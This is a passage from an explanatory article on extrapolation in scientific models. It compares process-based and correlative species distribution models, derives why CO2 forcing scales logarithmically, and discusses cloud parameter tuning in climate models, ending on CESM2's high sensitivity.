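where *a* is the number of cells in which the model and the pollen both have the tree, *b* the number in which only the model has it and *c* the number in which only the pollen does. If the pollen shows a tree in 20 cells, and a model finds 15 of those and wrongly adds 10 others, the score is 30/45, or 0.67. Cells where both lack the tree don't count, so a model gains nothing from a species being absent from most of the continent.

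### Skill against dissimilarity

Every kind of model performed worse as the climate grew less like that of the twentieth century, but at different rates. The table gives the slope from regressing the score on climatic dissimilarity.

| Models | Data used for calibration | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative | Places where the species occurs | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.91 |
| Process-based, "fitted" | Places where the species occurs | −6.07 | −8.62 to −3.55 |
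| Process-based, "expert" | Measurements of the processes | −4.44 | −7.07 to −1.77 |

The regression's slopes are in log-odds, so they are easier to interpret when converted to changes in score. If three models all score 0.60 in some climate and dissimilarity then rises by 0.1, the slopes imply that the correlative model drops to 0.33, the fitted process-based model to 0.45 and the expert one to 0.49.

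Over the last 8,200 years, the correlative and process-based models matched the pollen record about equally well, although the correlative models match today's map more closely. Before that, the correlative models did clearly worse than both versions of the process-based models.

### What the double calibration separates

The table has two rows for the process-based models because the team calibrated PHENOFIT and CASTANEA in two ways. For the expert version, the parameters came from measurements, the literature or observations of individual processes, and specialists rejected values that experiments had shown to be implausible. For the fitted version, a search algorithm adjusted the parameters until the output matched where the species occurs today, which is how modellers calibrate a correlative model. Estimating physiological parameters from a species' distribution in this way is called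 inverse calibration.

Without the fitted version, an advantage for the process-based models would have been hard to interpret, because expert models differ from correlative ones both in their equations and in the data behind their parameters. The fitted models share their calibration data with the correlative ones, so a difference between those two points to the equations. That difference is large (−6.07 against −11.0), and the two intervals come close but do not overlap. The fitted models share their equations with the expert models, so a difference between those two points to the data. That difference is small (−6.07 against −4.44) relative to the intervals, which share about two thirds of their width. Van der Meersch and colleagues conclude that the processes in the model matter more for extrapolation than the method of calibration.

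In this case, the process-based models fitted to maps extrapolated better than plain correlations, although Schymanski and colleagues warned that such models may do just as badly. The fitted versions even did better than the expert ones over the last 8,200 years, and no worse before that. Their equations came from decades of research on how trees deal with cold and drought, so they contained some experimental knowledge even when their parameters did not. That knowledge limits what fitting can do. Fitting can shift the date on which the leaves open, but it can't make an open flower hardier than a closed bud if the equations rule that out.

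PHENOFIT and CASTANEA used daily weather, whereas the correlative models used a few long-run summaries of it. Some of the advantage attributed to the process-based models' equations may come from the daily data, although a correlative model would have trouble using such data.

### How far to trust the hindcast

The process-based models gained their advantage almost entirely at the start of the simulated migration. When the team began the migration 11,500 years ago instead of 12,000, so that dissimilarity stayed below 0.3, the correlative and process-based models did about equally well. The difference came from where each model predicted trees could live during the few centuries before that, when the climate was very different. For example, some models had no holm oak in southern Spain at the start, so their simulated trees missed an important migration route and were still absent from large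 areas thousands of years later.

The team could not check those starting maps against pollen. They infer that the process-based maps were better because the migrations simulated from them ended in more accurate locations. That is reasonable, but a starting map could also help by being too generous. If a model marked too much of southern Europe as suitable 12,000 years ago, the test would not detect the error at that date, and the model's simulated trees would have shorter distances to cover later. The strongest evidence for process-based models in a strongly novel climate therefore concerns a short period that nobody has observed directly.

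The hindcast took its past climate from a single simulation by the climate model HadCM3B. The simulation agrees well in general with ice-core records, but an error in its European winters would have gone into every species model, and a model that depends on the date of the last frost might react quite differently from one that uses the average minimum of the coldest month. The hindcast also tested the models in a colder Europe, so it gives more evidence about how they handle frost than about how they will handle heat.

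The comparison covered only five tree species, all among the best studied in the world. All the models lost skill at about the same rate for beech, while the correlative ones fell behind most clearly for the deciduous oaks. No model predicted holm oak well, even in recent millennia. In every model, deciduous oaks failed to reach the British Isles before the rising sea opened the Strait of Dover. The migration rules may have caused this, since jays and people can carry acorns further than the simulation allowed, or all the models may have started the oaks too far south.

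### Australian trees overseas

A modeller can also test extrapolation in space. Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model*, did this with 664 species of acacias and eucalypts, which people have planted around the world. They calibrated models on Australian records and then tried to predict where the species grow abroad.

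Their process-based model, the TTR-SDM, simulates a plant's growth from monthly temperature, soil moisture and sunlight, plus soil nitrogen. Carbon uptake is a trapezoidal function of temperature. It is zero when the air is too cold, rises to a plateau, and falls back to zero when the air is too hot. The most limiting factor sets the rate, so temperature may limit a plant in winter and dry soil may limit it in summer. The model runs until the plant's mass stops changing, then converts that mass into a probability of finding the species. Higgins and colleagues estimated the corners of the trapezoids and the other parameters by inverse calibration, using only the Australian records.

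The trapezoidal curve prevents some of the worst extrapolations described for correlative models because it must fall at high temperatures, whereas a logistic curve can keep rising. But if the records end before the species reaches its upper temperature limit, the data still don't determine the temperature at which the curve starts to fall.

Higgins and colleagues also made a second version that replaced the fitted curves for carbon uptake with the Farquhar model, a standard set of equations for the biochemistry of photosynthesis. They used the same Farquhar parameter values for every species, which left 21 parameters to estimate from the records instead of 29.

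In Australia, the correlative model MaxEnt fitted best, with a median AUC of 0.99 against 0.97 for both versions of the TTR-SDM. Outside Australia, the median fell to 0.59 for MaxEnt, 0.73 for the standard TTR-SDM and 0.755 for the version with the Farquhar equations. For *Acacia saligna*, a small tree with 322 records there, MaxEnt correctly predicted 69, the standard version 219 and the Farquhar version 262. MaxEnt predicted the species in South Africa's Western Cape but not in Ethiopia, Mexico, California or on the Iberian Peninsula, where it also grows.

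The team scored each overseas location with the novelty measure of Mesgaran and colleagues. In conditions like Australia's, all three models were about equally likely to predict a record correctly. As conditions grew less familiar, that likelihood fell for all three, fastest for MaxEnt and slowest for the Farquhar version. This agrees with the pollen hindcast, which did not test the effect of replacing fitted parameters with established theory. Here, replacing eight fitted parameters with general biochemistry hardly changed the fit in Australia and improved the predictions overseas, as expected if the established theory is what helps the model extrapolate.

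Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their test was not entirely fair to MaxEnt. They ran it with default settings, on environmental data chosen to suit the TTR-SDM, and with fewer pseudo-absences than MaxEnt users normally supply. Half of the pseudo-absences came from outside Australia, so a flexible model fitted to them could classify foreign climates as unsuitable. MaxEnt did predict too few overseas locations for every species tested. In an earlier comparison by other researchers, MaxEnt's predictions for new regions were among the best.

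The overseas results also cover only 46 of the 664 species, because the rest had too few records abroad. Some of the 46 are still spreading, and land managers may be holding others back, so a species can be absent from places that suit it. The median of 0.755 is only about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

### Simulated species and a fish

Ecologists have also tested process-based range models on virtual species, whose births, deaths and movements they specified themselves. One such benchmark compared purely correlative models with several kinds of model that included processes. Some added dispersal, or a fuller model of population growth, to a correlative map. Another kind estimated the population processes directly from the data.

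Under the current climate, the model that estimated population processes directly performed best, but only marginally. Under climate change, no process-based model was clearly best, but all of them did substantially better than the purely correlative ones. When the simulated species had more complex life histories and interacted with one another, a correlative model with simple dispersal added was often the most reliable. Including processes therefore helped, but adding more of them did not always improve accuracy further. An elaborate population model has more components that can be wrong, and in the benchmark, choices about a model's structure could also change its accuracy a great deal.

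A test on a real animal points the same way over a shorter period. Fredston, Ovando and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic range models improve the near-term forecast for a marine species*, modelled the summer flounder, a flatfish whose range is moving north along the east coast of the United States. They divided the sea from North Carolina to the Canadian border into ten strips and followed the numbers of fish of each age in each strip, including the young that survive, the deaths from fishing and other causes, and the adults that move next door. Temperature enters through the factor

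*I* = exp(−½((*T* − *τ*)/*ω*)²)

where *τ* is the best temperature for the fish and *ω* sets how quickly conditions worsen on either side. With *τ* at 15 °C and *ω* at 3, the factor is 1 at 15 °C, 0.61 at 18 °C and 0.14 at 21 °C. In one version of the model it multiplies the number of young fish. In other versions it changes the death rate or steers the movement of adults.

Fredston and colleagues fitted the models to surveys from 1972 to 2006 and forecast the years 2007 to 2016. The best versions predicted the centre and edges of the range more accurately than either a correlative model or the assumption that the fish would stay where they were. Many tests of species models leave out that second comparison. But this test covered only one species and one decade, and these versions were the best of several. The team also estimated the temperature curve from the survey data, so forecasts for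 water warmer than any in the surveys would depend on the bell shape they assumed.

### What the equations leave out

Physiological models usually leave out competitors, predators and diseases. If a faster-growing rival shades a tree out of the warm end of its range, a model with measured parameters will wrongly map that end as suitable. Inverse calibration corrects the map but gets the physiology wrong, because it can reproduce the tree's absence only by lowering its heat tolerance. Higgins and colleagues make this point about their own model, whose parameters reflected the effects of Australian competitors that were absent in California.

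PHENOFIT and CASTANEA each simulate an average adult tree, which is a problem if populations have adapted to their local climates. If every population of ponderosa pine has done so, as Perret and colleagues suggested to explain the species' tree rings, a single set of parameters cannot describe the species. A model of the average tree would predict that warming benefits trees at cool sites when in fact it harms them, much as a correlative model does. Animals can also differ between populations. Cane toads tolerate cold differently in different parts of the area they have invaded, so measurements on one population are a poor guide to how far the species can spread. Modellers can give each population its own parameters, but they have to measure them all.

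Values measured in the laboratory can also fail in the field, where factors excluded from a growth chamber affect the same process. Van der Meersch and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their expert models did worse than the fitted ones over recent millennia. Some values, such as the dryness at which half of a tree's water-carrying vessels fill with air, transfer well because they vary little across a species' range. Others vary from place to place, and nobody can properly measure some quantities, such as the state of a dormant bud.

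The weather data in a model may also differ from the conditions the organism experiences. Briscoe and colleagues note that many processes happen over hours and centimetres, while the usual climate maps give long-term averages for squares a kilometre across. These maps don't show the climate of a beetle under bark or a mussel on a tidal rock, and an accurate lethal temperature is of little use without the temperature of the bark or the rock.

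All of this makes process-based models a lot of work to build. They are also hard to compare, because each group of ecologists has tended to use its own species, data and scoring. Climate scientists have long run their models on common experiments, and a large group of ecologists now plans to do the same. *A protocol for the biodiversity model intercomparison project* (Velazco, Briscoe and colleagues, 2026) sets out how they will give 13 types of model the same data on 72 species, including North American birds, Finnish plants, European freshwater invertebrates and vertebrates of the Australian wet tropics. Three of the 13 are simple baselines, one of which predicts that each place will keep its average of the last ten years. The models will first predict historical records that the modellers held back, and only then project the future. The protocol came out in September 2026, and the comparison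 is still to come. The historical records should show which models forecast well under moderate change, but they come from modern monitoring. For climates as unfamiliar as Europe's was 12,000 years ago, the fossil record will remain the main test.

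## Why the effect of carbon dioxide can be computed beyond the observed range

All the species models above take their future weather from a climate model, and that weather depends first on how much heat the added carbon dioxide traps. The air contained about 280 parts per million of the gas before industrialisation and 423 in 2024. A standard experiment in climate modelling quadruples the pre-industrial amount, to about 1,120 parts per million.

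How strongly a carbon dioxide molecule absorbs radiation depends on the wavelength and on the temperature and pressure of the air around it. An atmosphere with four times as much carbon dioxide is outside the observed range, but its pressure still falls from about 1 bar at the ground to almost nothing, its temperatures still lie mostly between −75 and 30 °C, and almost 99.9 per cent of its molecules are still other gases. Laboratories can reproduce all of these conditions. Engineers can similarly calculate how the steel in an untried building will deform by using a formula they have already tested.

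### The absorption band

The Earth loses heat to space as infrared radiation, and the surface and air emit more of it when they are warmer. A carbon dioxide molecule is a row of three atoms with the carbon in the middle, and it can bend when it absorbs radiation with a wavelength of about 15 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), close to the peak of the Earth's emission. Spectroscopists usually give the wavenumber instead, the number of waves per centimetre, which is 667 for this radiation.

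Romps, Seeley and Edman (2022), in *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm*, start from how absorption by carbon dioxide varies around the centre of its absorption band. At the centre, one metre of air at ground level absorbs nearly all the radiation. Absorption falls by about half every 9 wavenumbers on either side. At the edges of the band, 200 wavenumbers from the centre, radiation passes through the whole depth of a dry atmosphere almost unhindered.

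*Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine, 2024) derives this shape from the structure of the molecule, treated as three masses joined by springs. The molecule can also stretch, with both oxygen atoms moving outwards together, at a frequency almost exactly twice that of the bending. The two motions therefore exchange energy, like two pendulums hanging from the same string, which produces extra absorption on both sides of the centre. With this included, the calculated absorption falls off at nearly the measured rate. The resulting forcing is 5.1 watts per square metre per doubling, compared with 3.7 from detailed calculations, and Wordsworth and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to their simplified treatment of the atmosphere. Some of their inputs, such as the strength of the coupling between the two motions, originally came from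 the gas's own spectrum, but none came from the record of past warming.

### From the band to the logarithm

Radiation from low in the atmosphere may not reach space, because the gas above absorbs it again. Optical depth measures how much absorption lies between a given level and space. Where it is much greater than 1, little of the radiation escapes, and where it is much less than 1, there is too little gas to emit much. So most of the radiation that escapes at a given wavenumber starts near the level where the optical depth equals 1, the emission level. In simplified form,

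*τ* ∝ *q* × *κ* × *p*²

where *τ* is the optical depth, *q* the concentration of carbon dioxide, *κ* its absorption strength at that wavenumber and *p* the pressure. Pressure counts twice because there is more gas overhead at higher pressure, and because collisions in denser air broaden the absorption lines, which strengthens absorption across most of the band. Setting *τ* to 1 gives the pressure at the emission level:

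*p* ∝ 1/√(*qκ*)

If the emission level at some wavenumber is at 0.5 bar, about 5.5 kilometres up, doubling the carbon dioxide concentration moves it to 0.5/√2, or 0.35 bar, about 8 kilometres up. The air there is colder and emits less, so the Earth loses less heat at that wavenumber.

Sorting the wavenumbers into groups, each absorbing half as strongly as the one before, makes it possible to add up the effect over the whole band. Absorption halves about every 9 wavenumbers on each side of the centre, so each group is about 17 wavenumbers wide, counting both sides. Doubling the concentration makes each group absorb as strongly as its stronger neighbour did, so it moves up to that neighbour's old emission level. In the middle of the band these moves cancel, because the next group replaces each one that moves up. The net change is that one more group emits from the cold stratosphere, the layer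 that begins about 10 to 16 kilometres up, and one fewer emits from the warm surface. Romps and colleagues compare the band to a freight train climbing from the ground into the stratosphere, moving forward one car per doubling. Each doubling moves a group of the same size, so the effect grows by equal steps and is logarithmic in concentration.

The size of the step follows from the two temperatures. Near the centre of the band, a surface at 16 °C emits about 0.42 watts per square metre per wavenumber, and a stratosphere at −68 °C emits about 0.10. When emission across 17 wavenumbers shifts from the surface to the stratosphere, heat loss falls by 17 × (0.42 − 0.10), or 5.4 watts per square metre. In the real atmosphere, water vapour and clouds already block some of this radiation, so the global average reduction is about 4 watts per square metre.

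Some researchers argue that the forcing is logarithmic because emission levels rise through a lower atmosphere that cools steadily with height, and that the shape of the absorption band is irrelevant. Romps and colleagues tested this explanation on hypothetical atmospheres. In one, a uniformly cold atmosphere sat on a warm surface, with no gradual cooling, and the forcing was still logarithmic. In another, the lower atmosphere was normal but the stratosphere was as warm as the surface, and doubling carbon dioxide produced no forcing. The dispute matters for extrapolation because warming changes how quickly air cools with height, and if the rival explanation were right, the forcing would change in proportion.

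The temperature contrast also explains an exception over the high plateau of Antarctica, where the stratosphere is sometimes warmer than the ground. Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus point out in *Analytical Models of Instantaneous Radiative Forcing across Opacity Regimes* that adding carbon dioxide there at first increases the loss of heat to space.

### Where the law holds

The derivation needs five properties, which Romps and colleagues checked against detailed calculations:

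1. The 15-micron band produces most of the forcing. At pre-industrial and present concentrations it accounts for 82 to 86 per cent of the effect of a doubling.
2. The band's wavenumbers are evenly distributed over the logarithm of absorption strength, so the groups are the same size. This holds over six powers of ten.
3. The logarithm of the pressure at the emission level falls in a straight line as the logarithm of *qκ* rises, so the groups all move together.
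4. The weakest absorbers in the band emit from the surface, and the strongest from in or near the stratosphere.
5. A given change in temperature alters emission by almost the same amount at every wavenumber in the band. Assuming it is exactly the same causes a typical error of 7 per cent.

All five hold reasonably well from 4 to 4,096 parts per million, a range of ten doublings that covers every concentration of the past 300 million years and any plausible future one. Below 4 parts per million, even at the wavelengths carbon dioxide absorbs most strongly, the emission comes from too low in the atmosphere. Above 4,096, other absorption bands become important. In the doubling from 2,048 to 4,096, the 15-micron band already supplies only 61 per cent of the forcing, and a band near 10 microns supplies 27 per cent.

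Outside this range, forcing is no longer logarithmic, but it can still be predicted from physics. At a few parts per billion, carbon dioxide would be too thin to block radiation fully at any wavenumber, so each added molecule would add as much forcing as the last. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated the forcing at such concentrations and found that it increases linearly. The forcing from the refrigerant gas CFC-12 is linear today for the same reason, while that from methane and nitrous oxide falls between linear and logarithmic. Calculations become less reliable at very high carbon dioxide concentrations. According to *Radiative forcings for 28 potential Archean greenhouse gases* (2014), a study of the Earth's atmosphere more than 2.5 billion years ago, radiation models can differ widely at these concentrations because they use different approximations for absorption within and between spectral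 lines.

Fitting a curve to the historical period would not have revealed any of these limits. With 4 watts per square metre per doubling, the forcing at 423 parts per million is 4 × log₂(423/280), or 2.4. If a modeller without a theory drew a straight line from zero at 280 to 2.4 at 423, the line at 350 would be only 0.12 below the logarithmic curve, or about 10 per cent. Feng, Paynter and colleagues (2026) note in *A strong constraint on radiative forcing of well-mixed greenhouse gases* that satellite estimates of greenhouse forcing often have larger uncertainties than that. At 1,120 parts per million, though, the line gives 14 watts per square metre and the logarithm gives 8. As with the tree whose upper temperature limit lay just beyond the survey data, the two curves nearly coincide where there are data and separate where the forecast is needed. Here, however, laboratory physics shows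 which curve to use.

### Checking the calculation line by line

The derivation above is simplified. For precise values, scientists use line-by-line models, which divide the atmosphere into layers and the infrared spectrum into very narrow slices. For each slice and layer, the model adds up the absorption from nearby spectral lines in a database of measured values, then follows the radiation up and down through the layers. The instantaneous forcing is the difference in net radiation between two runs with the same temperatures but different amounts of carbon dioxide.

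*Benchmark Calculations of Radiative Forcing by Greenhouse Gases* (Pincus, Buehler and colleagues, 2020) compared six such models. The comparison left out clouds and used 100 columns of air, chosen from more than 800,000 so that their average would match the global one. For the rise in greenhouse gases since pre-industrial times, the models gave an average forcing of 2.83 watts per square metre, with a standard deviation below 0.025. The table shows the models' average forcing for carbon dioxide alone. The value for each doubling is computed from the totals in the paper.

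| Doubling of carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Added instantaneous forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| 139 to 278 | 2.70 |
| 278 to 556 | 2.71 |
| 556 to 1,112 | 2.73 |
| 1,112 to 2,224 | 2.77 |

The steps are almost equal, as the theory predicts. They are smaller than 4 because the calculation holds the stratosphere at its present temperature. The real stratosphere cools within months when carbon dioxide rises, and then emits less heat to space. For the carbon dioxide added so far, Pincus and colleagues estimate that this cooling increases the clear-sky forcing at the top of the atmosphere by 57 per cent. Clouds reduce the instantaneous forcing by about a quarter.

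Line-by-line models rely on much the same spectroscopic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Mlynczak, Daniels and colleagues (2016), in *The spectroscopic foundation of radiative forcing of climate by carbon dioxide*, therefore tested how much errors in the data could affect the calculated forcing. They did so partly to answer the physicist William Happer, who had argued that modellers greatly overestimate the forcing by using an unsuitable formula for the shape of the lines. They varied the shapes, strengths and widths of the lines by amounts that reflect how well each is known, and recalculated the forcing in five standard atmospheres, from the tropics to the subarctic winter. The combined uncertainty in the forcing was 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. They found that the formula Happer criticised does overestimate the forcing if the model extends each line too far from its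 centre, but current line-by-line models already correct for this.

Changing the line strengths by up to 20 per cent had almost no effect, and the derivation suggests why. If every molecule absorbed 20 per cent more, the effect would equal that of having 20 per cent more gas both before and after the doubling. The whole band would start slightly higher, but a doubling would still move one group of the same width.

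Line-by-line calculations take too much computation for climate models to run at every place and time step, so the models use fast parameterisations, which are much less accurate. Feng and colleagues found that six climate models disagreed about the forcing from quadrupled carbon dioxide mainly because of their radiation codes. When the team ran one code on the atmospheres of all six, the spread in instantaneous infrared forcing shrank from 1.31 to 0.2 watts per square metre. Correcting each model's error gave a total forcing of 8.16 ± 0.41, close to the 8 given by the simple rule. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had given 7.98 ± 0.76. The narrower range comes from only six models and assumes that a smaller error in the infrared part carries over to the total.

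### Departures from the law

The logarithmic law is an approximation even between 4 and 4,096 parts per million. In *State Dependence of CO2 Effective Radiative Forcing from 1/16× to 16×CO2* (2025), Mitevski, Polvani and colleagues doubled carbon dioxide four times from its pre-industrial level, and halved it four times, in a climate model with fixed sea surface temperatures. They left 20 years between steps for the atmosphere to adjust. They measured the effective forcing, which includes the quick changes in the stratosphere and clouds but not the warming of the sea. Doubling carbon dioxide from a sixteenth of its pre-industrial level added 2.8 watts per square metre, and doubling it from eight times its pre-industrial level added 4.5.

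The theory predicts a change in this direction because the forcing from each doubling depends on the temperature contrast between the surface and the stratosphere, and the stratosphere is colder when there is more carbon dioxide. Across the experiment, the temperature about 30 kilometres up fell from −13 to −68 °C. To separate the effect of the gas from that of the temperatures, Mitevski and colleagues held the starting temperatures at their pre-industrial values in a simpler model of a single column of air. The instantaneous forcing per doubling then stayed nearly constant over the whole range.

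Smaller departures are harder to explain. The stratosphere's temperature changes more per step at low carbon dioxide than at high, and Mitevski and colleagues can explain this only tentatively. Two methods of calculating the atmosphere's quick adjustments gave opposite trends. These problems matter less for the two doublings from 280 to 1,120 parts per million than for the extremes of the experiment.

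### From forcing to warming

Two other parts of a climate model extrapolate well because they rest on general physical laws. One is the conservation of energy. Apart from a trickle of heat from its interior, the Earth exchanges energy with its surroundings only by radiation, so any imbalance between what arrives and what leaves must warm or cool it. To a good approximation,

*N* = *F* − *λ*Δ*T*

where *N* is the net heat flowing into the planet, most of it into the oceans, *F* is the forcing and Δ*T* the warming so far. The feedback parameter *λ* is the extra heat the Earth loses for each degree of warming. If *F* is 4 and *λ* is 1.25, then after 2 degrees of warming the planet is still gaining 4 − 2.5, or 1.5 watts per square metre. Warming stops when *N* reaches zero, at Δ*T* = *F*/*λ*, or 3.2 degrees.

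Conservation of energy holds in any climate, but it doesn't determine the value of *λ*. For a black planet with no atmosphere and a surface at 15 °C, the law of thermal radiation gives a *λ* of 5.4 watts per square metre per degree, so a forcing of 4 watts per square metre would warm it by only 0.7 degrees. On the real Earth *λ* is smaller, largely because of water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

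The amount of water vapour that air can hold follows the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, a result of nineteenth-century thermodynamics for a liquid in balance with its vapour:

(1/*e*) × d*e*/d*T* = *L*/(*RT*²)

Here *e* is the saturation vapour pressure, *L* the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (about 2.5 million joules), *R* the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per degree) and *T* the temperature in kelvin. The right-hand side is 6.5 per cent per degree at 15 °C and 7.3 per cent at 0 °C, hence the usual figure of about 7 per cent. Three degrees of warming would let the air hold over a fifth more water. Laboratories have confirmed the relation at temperatures far above any that weather produces, so a warmer climate stays within the range where it has been tested.

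The Clausius-Clapeyron relation gives the maximum amount of vapour that air can hold, and air usually holds less. How much it holds depends on where it rises, loses moisture as precipitation and sinks again. In climate models, which simulate these motions, relative humidity (the percentage of the maximum that the air holds) mostly changes little with warming. If so, the actual amount of vapour rises at the same rate as the maximum, about 7 per cent per degree. Climatologists could test this response when the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet.

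This increase in water vapour makes the air more opaque as it warms. At many wavenumbers, the emission level climbs to where the air is about as cold as it was at the old level, so the Earth loses little extra heat there. Most of the extra heat escapes through a window between about 700 and 1,200 wavenumbers, where water vapour absorbs weakly. Wordsworth and colleagues calculated *λ* from that window alone and got 2.3. With their forcing of 5.1, this gives 2.2 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

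That estimate leaves out clouds and the melting of reflective snow and ice. The IPCC's best estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3 degrees, with a very likely range of 2 to 5, corresponding to *λ* from about 1.85 down to 0.74. If *λ* stayed constant as the planet warmed, the 8 watts per square metre from quadrupled carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by 4 to 10 degrees. Much of the uncertainty comes from how clouds respond.

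## Clouds, tuning and the ice-age test

A climate model divides the planet into squares and solves equations for how air and water move between them. In most global models the squares are 25 to 300 kilometres wide. Most clouds are much smaller and can't be simulated individually, so a parameterisation estimates how much cloud a square contains from its average temperature, humidity and wind. Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017), in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, explain that models approximate some processes, such as radiation, mainly to save computing time. Clouds and turbulence are harder because they involve motions of many sizes at once, and a model can represent them only in simplified form.

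### From humidity to cloud

The air in a square is never equally moist everywhere, so clouds form in its dampest parts before the average humidity reaches 100 per cent. A common rule for the share of the square that clouds cover is

*C* = 1 − √((1 − *H*) / (1 − *H*c))

where *H* is the average relative humidity and *H*c is the humidity at which the first clouds appear. If *H*c is 0.8, a square with a humidity of 0.9 is 29 per cent cloudy. If *H*c is 0.7, the same square is 42 per cent cloudy. The right value depends on how unevenly moisture is distributed within a square, and basic physics doesn't supply it.

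Other cloud formulas need numbers such as how fast ice crystals fall or how large droplets must grow before they turn into rain. More elaborate schemes compute clouds from one or many plumes of warm, moist air rising through the square, but these also contain numbers that observations only loosely constrain.

Modellers choose such numbers by tuning. The Earth receives about 340 watts per square metre of sunlight and must return almost exactly as much energy to space. An error of 1 watt per square metre in a model's balance typically shifts its global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, about as much as the world warmed over the industrial era. Clouds reflect roughly 50 watts per square metre of sunlight and hold back roughly 30 of heat, so a 2 per cent change in their reflection shifts the balance by 1 watt per square metre. Satellites cannot measure the effect of clouds that precisely.

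Modellers often adjust the fall speed of ice crystals. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat. Modellers change the speed until the absorbed sunlight and the lost heat are both close to the observed 240 watts per square metre. Of the 23 modelling centres that Hourdin and colleagues surveyed in 2014, 22 adjusted parameters in this way, and 70 per cent rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target. The centres most often adjusted cloud microphysics, the formulas for how droplets and crystals form and grow.

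### Why clouds dominate the spread in sensitivity

Tuning makes today's clouds roughly right, but climate sensitivity depends on how clouds change as the planet warms. Suppose everything except clouds gives a feedback parameter *λ* of 1.7, so that a forcing of 4 watts per square metre warms the planet by 2.4 degrees. If clouds reflect 0.4 watts less sunlight for each degree of warming, *λ* drops to 1.3 and the warming rises to 3.1 degrees. If they reflect 0.8 watts less, *λ* is 0.9 and the warming is 4.4 degrees. Each 0.4-watt change is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that clouds reflect, and the second adds more warming than the first because the sensitivity is already higher.

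Some cloud changes amplify warming and others slow it. Low clouds over tropical oceans mostly cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, so warming increases if they thin out. Clouds between 0 °C and about −35 °C can contain both ice crystals and supercooled water, which is liquid below its freezing point. Liquid clouds reflect more sunlight than ice clouds, so when warming turns ice into liquid, the clouds brighten and slow the warming. The more ice there is to begin with, the stronger this effect.

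In 2013, modellers at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg found that correcting several programming errors in their atmosphere model had doubled its climate sensitivity to about 7 °C, because its low tropical clouds now dissipated rapidly with warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* how the team lowered the sensitivity again. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the air around them, which left more moisture at the height where clouds form. The team could estimate the sensitivity of each new version overnight by running the atmosphere model once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer.

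The developers of one climate model aimed for a sensitivity of 3 °C, to match the warming since the nineteenth century, and ended at 2.8 °C. They acknowledge that they based the target on their collective experience in 2014 rather than on an elaborate estimate. The final figure is therefore not independent evidence about the sensitivity of the real planet. Modelling centres disagree about this practice. In a 2014 survey, 35 per cent rated twentieth-century warming a very important or decisive target, while 30 per cent did not consider it at all.

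### Dyson's objection

The physicist Freeman Dyson objected to climate models for much the same reason that ecologists distrust correlative models. In a 2007 interview, later republished in the Global Warming Policy Foundation's *The Scientist As Rebel*, Dyson said the models contain "fudge factors" that modellers have fitted to the existing climate, so they roughly agree with observations. He saw no reason to expect the same factors to work in a world with more carbon dioxide.

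In *Heretical Thoughts About Science and Society* (2007), Dyson wrote that climate models describe the motions of the atmosphere and oceans very well, but clouds, dust, and the chemistry and biology of the land very poorly. Scientific American's *Freeman Dyson and the irresistible urge to be contrary about climate change* reported that in a later talk Dyson said the models had about 100 fitted parameters and were useful for understanding climate but not for predicting it. He added that nobody should believe a model without comparing it with the real world, which has been through large climate changes before.

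Many climate scientists had little patience with Dyson's wider views on global warming, and the climate science blog RealClimate (2011) accused him of sweeping claims that were demonstrably wrong. His point about fitted factors still applies to a number like *H*c, since moisture could vary differently within a square in a warmer world, though not to the direct effect of carbon dioxide on radiation, which comes from laboratory spectroscopy. Hourdin and colleagues have a similar worry, which they call overtuning, that a model may get some things right for the wrong reasons.

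We can measure how much harm the fitted numbers do outside today's climate, and Dyson's own remark about past climates suggests how to test this. Scientific American's article pointed out that modellers had already compared their models with past climates.

### Errors that cancel

Matching the warming of the twentieth century is a weaker test than it seems. Factories, power stations and vehicles release aerosols, tiny particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, and nobody knows precisely how much greenhouse warming they have offset. Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming during a period of steadily growing forcing as

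Δ*T* = *F* / (*λ* + *κ*)

where *κ* is the heat that the deep ocean takes up for each degree of warming. The table applies this to two imaginary models that both have a *κ* of 0.75 and a greenhouse forcing of 2.7 watts per square metre today.

| | Lower sensitivity | Higher sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback parameter *λ* | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Climate sensitivity | 3.2 °C | 5.7 °C |
| Aerosol forcing today (W/m²) | −1.0 | −1.5 |
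| Warming so far | 0.85 °C | 0.83 °C |
| Warming at a greenhouse forcing of 6, without aerosols | 3.0 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Ice-age temperature change at a forcing of −7 | −5.6 °C | −10.0 °C |

The two models give almost the same temperature change today because stronger aerosol cooling in one offsets its higher sensitivity. Their results diverge when greenhouse gases grow and aerosols don't. They diverge even more in an ice age, which lasts long enough for the deep ocean to adjust, so *κ* drops out of the equation and the temperature change is *F*/*λ*.

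Something like this may have happened in practice. Hourdin and colleagues report that Kiehl found in 2007 that models with a high sensitivity tended to have a small total forcing, which made their simulations of past warming more alike than they should have been. The pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. The timing of past warming is also somewhat informative. Mauritsen and Roeckner found that combining a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling would have made the second half of the twentieth century too cold. But random climate variations can change a century's warming by about 0.1 °C in either direction, so even a perfect model need not match the record exactly.

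### A model that failed the ice age

CESM2, the second version of the Community Earth System Model led by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reproduced the size of twentieth-century warming well and matched many observations better than its predecessor. Its clouds over the Southern Ocean were more realistic because they contained more supercooled water. But its climate sensitivity was between 5.3 and 5.6 °C, depending on how it was calculated, up from between 2 and 4 °C in all earlier versions.

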